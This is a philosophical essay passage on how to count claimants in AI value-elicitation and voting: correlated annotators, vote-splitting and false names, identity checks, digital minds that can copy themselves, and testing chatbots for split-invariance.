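Suppose five annotators vote on whether a chatbot's answer is true. Three of them rely on the same website, which is right 80% of the time. The other two judge independently, and each is also right 80% of the time. The three always outvote the other two, so the majority is right 80% of the time. If the developer counts the three as one vote, she has three independent votes, and the majority is right almost 90% of the time.

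Merging helps here because the votes are evidence about a fact. If the question is how the chatbot should treat the annotators, the three who agree have three claims, regardless of where they got their opinions. Many consultations ask both kinds of question, so an organiser may need to count the same people differently for each.

### Counting views instead of heads

Developers sometimes consult people mainly to find considerations they have missed. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a design that might suit this purpose, with ethical principles as the voters. Each respondent would rank a chatbot's answers and explain the ranking by how well the answers satisfy the principles on a fixed list. The system would learn to rate answers on each principle separately and to combine the ratings. If privacy was already on the list, a thousand more respondents who cared about it wouldn't add another voter.

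There is a reasonable case for representing views in this way. A few people may notice a serious problem that a head count would give little weight. The system also affects some who can't answer a survey, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals may need someone to represent them.

A head count can also hide voters' doubts. Suppose 100 people each think it 60% likely that a chatbot should stay neutral about elections, and 40% likely that it should give its opinion when asked. If each votes for the view she finds more likely, neutrality wins 100 to 0. If they can divide their votes in proportion to their credences, the result is 60 to 40, and the developer learns that nobody was very sure.

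But only people and other beings with interests can suffer from a bad decision. Giving each view an equal vote can also treat the people who hold those views very unequally. If 900 people hold one view and 100 hold another, each member of the smaller group has nine times as much influence as each member of the larger one. The smaller group could gain even more influence by describing its view as two.

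A menu of principles has the same weakness, because honesty and accuracy could be listed as one entry or two. False names could still do harm, because the system would learn from the respondents how to combine its ratings.

Letting each person divide one vote among several views seems better. A view's total would then depend on how many people held it and how confident they were. Listing a view twice would change nothing if its supporters divided the same share between the two entries. An identity check would still have to ensure that each person had only one vote. The main drawback is that people could exaggerate their confidence. Someone who is 60% confident in neutrality could give it their whole vote by claiming to be certain.

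### People who know the rule

Theories can't exaggerate or split themselves, and an agent can stipulate how her imaginary delegates behave, as Newberry and Ord do. An organiser can't stipulate how a company or a campaign group behaves. People who know the rule can look for ways to exploit it. In the random voting games, for example, a voter who tried every split could nearly always find one that helped.

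Rules that barely respond to numbers remove most of the incentive to split. Conitzer's theorem shows that when voters can freely add extra names, such a rule may have to choose between two options by coin toss, even if one leads by a million votes to one. An agent weighing moral theories doesn't need such a rule, because she can see when she has listed a theory twice. If she also has meaningful credences, a rule that ignores them discards her best information.

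Identity checks keep vote counts meaningful, but they also have to leave people free to vote as they wish. According to *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), a digital form of personhood should give every real person exactly one vote, give none to fake identities or companies posing as members of the public, and let people freely express what they really want. Almost all current forms of electronic voting fail the last requirement because they don't protect voters from coercion. The paper gives this as one of the main reasons most experts in voting security still recommend voting on paper and in person.

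Coercion matters when deciding who counts as one claimant because someone who can dictate ten people's votes has the same influence as someone with ten accounts, even though each of the ten would pass an identity check. A secret ballot helps because a person who buys or extorts a vote can't confirm how it was cast. But if a consultation publishes signed comments, that person can check whether people wrote what they were told to write.

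Even when the claimants are theories, whoever draws up the list may have a preferred result too. Kira would most enjoy the pork pie, and under My Favourite Theory she can have it if she lists her three forms of utilitarianism separately. She may sincerely think this is the natural way to divide her views.

Rerunning the rule under several groupings is a good check on this. If every reasonable grouping gives the same answer, Kira doesn't have to decide which is correct. Her four views can form 15 groupings, which she could work through in an afternoon, but ten theories can form 115,975. A computer could check that many if it could evaluate merged theories. Most of the groupings would make little sense, though, so she should decide which ones are reasonable before she sees their results.

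Sometimes the reasonable groupings will lead to different results, as they did for Sophie's grant. Rerunning the rule with each grouping would show her that the choice matters, but she would still need an argument for one of them.

An organiser can likewise publish consensus scores for two, three, four and five opinion groups. If she doesn't know which names in a vote are false, she can't rerun it without them, but she can work out how many false names it would take to change the result. A proposal that wins by 5,200 votes to 4,800 would still have won if 399 of its votes were false. That margin is comfortable if every voter needs a credential, but at the 50 cents per false comment that the broadband industry paid, 400 false votes would cost only $200.

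### Minds that people can copy

An exact clone of a theory is never a separate claimant, and two humans are hardly ever exact clones. But a mind running on a computer could be both an exact clone and a separate claimant.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider machines that have conscious experiences and desires and can reason and make their own decisions. If such minds exist, anyone with enough hardware could copy them as easily as other software. They could soon greatly outnumber humans, and ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over taxes and property rights.

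Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would change our constitutions to stop elections from depending on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One possibility is that anyone who created duplicates would have to share her own vote with them. This is a weight-preserving split for people. If someone made nine copies of herself, each of the ten people would have a tenth of a vote, and the total would remain one vote however many more copies they made.

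Vote-sharing would also let us hold an election without knowing how many persons there are, an advantage that Shulman and Bostrom don't mention. Votes would divide when a mind divided and add up when minds merged. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that "one person, one vote" presupposes people we can easily count, and that there may be no clear answer to how many persons make up an AI system that can copy itself at will and merge with its copies. It also argues that artificial persons could cooperate with others on fair terms, which makes the problem pressing.

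We would still need to decide who starts with a vote. A firm that manufactures a million minds has no vote to share with them. If copies instead shared the vote of the mind they were made from, a thief could copy someone nine times without her consent, alter the copies' opinions and take nine-tenths of her vote. A designer could also train a new mind that closely resembled an existing one and claim a full vote for it because it wasn't a copy.

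Sharing becomes harder to defend as the copies' lives diverge. In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a person, Shriya-1, and her newborn duplicate, Shriya-2. He thinks Shriya-2 should perhaps get half of Shriya-1's money, and may deserve just as much legal protection and freedom. If Shriya-2 can't vote, the two aren't fully equal, but if they get half a vote each, they are equal to each other and not to anyone else. Half votes might be acceptable on the first day, when the two want the same things, but after twenty years they could have little in common.

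To show the danger of giving every duplicate a full vote, Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates in time for an election. He suggests a waiting period before duplicates can vote, which would give them time to form their own opinions and make the scheme more expensive if Robo-Elon had to keep them running. But if he had designed them to stay loyal, the waiting period would only delay their million votes.

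A copy's vote could instead grow as it became less like the others. Its creator would have a reason to vary everything about the copies except their politics, such as their hobbies and tastes in music. Discounting near-duplicates has the same weakness unless the measure of similarity tracks only what affects their votes, but such a measure would also discount two humans who agreed.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose many claims that they don't fully endorse. One is that when people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the one-person-one-vote rule or regulate the production of such minds. Another is that society might give minds made by illegal mass-copying less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to reduce the incentive for such copying.

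This is in tension with another principle on their list, that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that overriding practical reasons could justify a difference. They may be right, but the copies would be penalised for somebody else's offence.

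Even if a thousand copies of a program shared one vote, their welfare might still count a thousand times. Bostrom and Shulman propose that, other things being equal, two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. In the earlier paper, they left open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same person. They also suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, because they could have more in common than one person's much younger and older selves.

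*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom, in their earlier paper, seem to conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One mind might have a stronger claim than any human, or many minds might have stronger claims in total. This distinction is sound, but we can't apply it to copies until we know how many people they are. If a thousand copies are a thousand people, each may have only an ordinary claim, and someone who takes the separateness of persons seriously might deny that those claims add up to one that overrides a human's. If they are one person running a thousand times, that person might have an unusually strong claim.

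Others think the approach stays too close to existing institutions. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* finds parts of Bostrom and Shulman's list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that its concepts don't fit. A comment in the online discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* doubts that democracy makes sense at all for computer emulations of human brains. It argues that equal rights suit humans because their abilities and needs are so similar, and warns that giving each running copy a vote would put a huge artificial restriction on legal copying.

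Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a peer to a human, and that giving an artefact legal personhood would therefore damage justice and democracy. If she is right, an election that admits only humans excludes nobody who deserves a vote. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* also reserves votes for natural persons.

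Being wrong could do serious harm. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system, Emma, whose mind is similar to an ordinary adult's. She would seem to have a similar interest in taking part in political decisions, but she can't vote, own property or choose to enter a binding contract. Her developer also doesn't let her form political opinions, for fear of annoying its users. If an AI like Emma is possible, an identity check that blocks false names would also block a real claimant.

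Someone unsure whether Emma is a person might give her part of a vote. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel discusses weighting AI systems' rights by our credence that they are persons. He objects that these credences would be hard to justify, and that large numbers of AI systems could still swing elections. At 10% credence, a million copies would have 100,000 votes.

The total can grow like this because the credences are about separate questions. Credences in rival moral theories must sum to 1 because at most one is true, but a million AI systems could all be persons. If they are exact copies, probably either all or none of them are persons, so the right total under one person, one vote would be a million or zero. Giving them 100,000 votes hedges between those possibilities, but it doesn't protect humans if someone can make another nine million copies.

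### What formal verification can prove

Split-invariance is a mathematical property, so someone can prove that a rule has it, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did for the weighted Nash solution.

Formal verification could extend such a proof to the code that implements the rule, which would be worthwhile because small details can break the property. The property would fail if a program rounded credences to whole seats. It would also fail if the program broke ties in favour of the option preferred by the claimant with the most weight, because a split can change which claimant that is.

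No proof about the rule can show that the names on its list belong to different people. Two consultations could produce identical lists of 1,000 responses even if 1,000 people took part in the first and only 900 in the second, one of whom used 101 names. The rule would receive the same input both times, so it would have to treat them alike. Telling them apart requires information from outside the list, such as a record of who enrolled in person.

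Cryptography can supply some of that information. With personhood credentials, a website can verify that nobody used the same credential twice, but it can't verify that the issuer gave each person only one. That requires an audit of the issuer.

In guaranteed safe AI, this weakness would lie in the specification. Suppose a developer bases a specification on the views given under the 1,000 names in the second consultation, then proves that its system meets that specification. The proof could be correct even if the extra 100 names had determined what the specification required.

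For theories, a verifier could confirm that Sophie's credences sum to 1 and that her rule is split-invariant. Neither check would show that 60% was the right credence in utilitarianism, or that she would have chosen the same figure if she had started with a different list of theories.

Proof is also less practical when the rule is a trained model. Bachmann and colleagues treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, which takes a user's request and the stakeholders' stated preferences and returns an answer. They think it is unreasonable to demand perfect guarantees from systems that are complex and often random, so they suggest measuring how often a system violates a requirement. To test participation, for example, a developer could compare the answers with and without each stakeholder's preferences, and count how often taking part left that stakeholder worse off.

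The same method could test for splits. A developer could give a chatbot ten stakeholders' preferences with equal weights, then repeat the test with one stakeholder entered as two identical ones, each with half the original weight. She would also need to run the original list twice, because a system with some randomness may change its answer even when the list stays the same.

If the split made no difference in 300 independent tests, she could be about 95% confident that it would matter less than 1% of the time in similar cases. That would be good evidence about accidental splits but weaker evidence about deliberate ones, because at a rate of 1%, someone who tried 1,000 splits would find about ten that changed the answer and could pick the most favorable.
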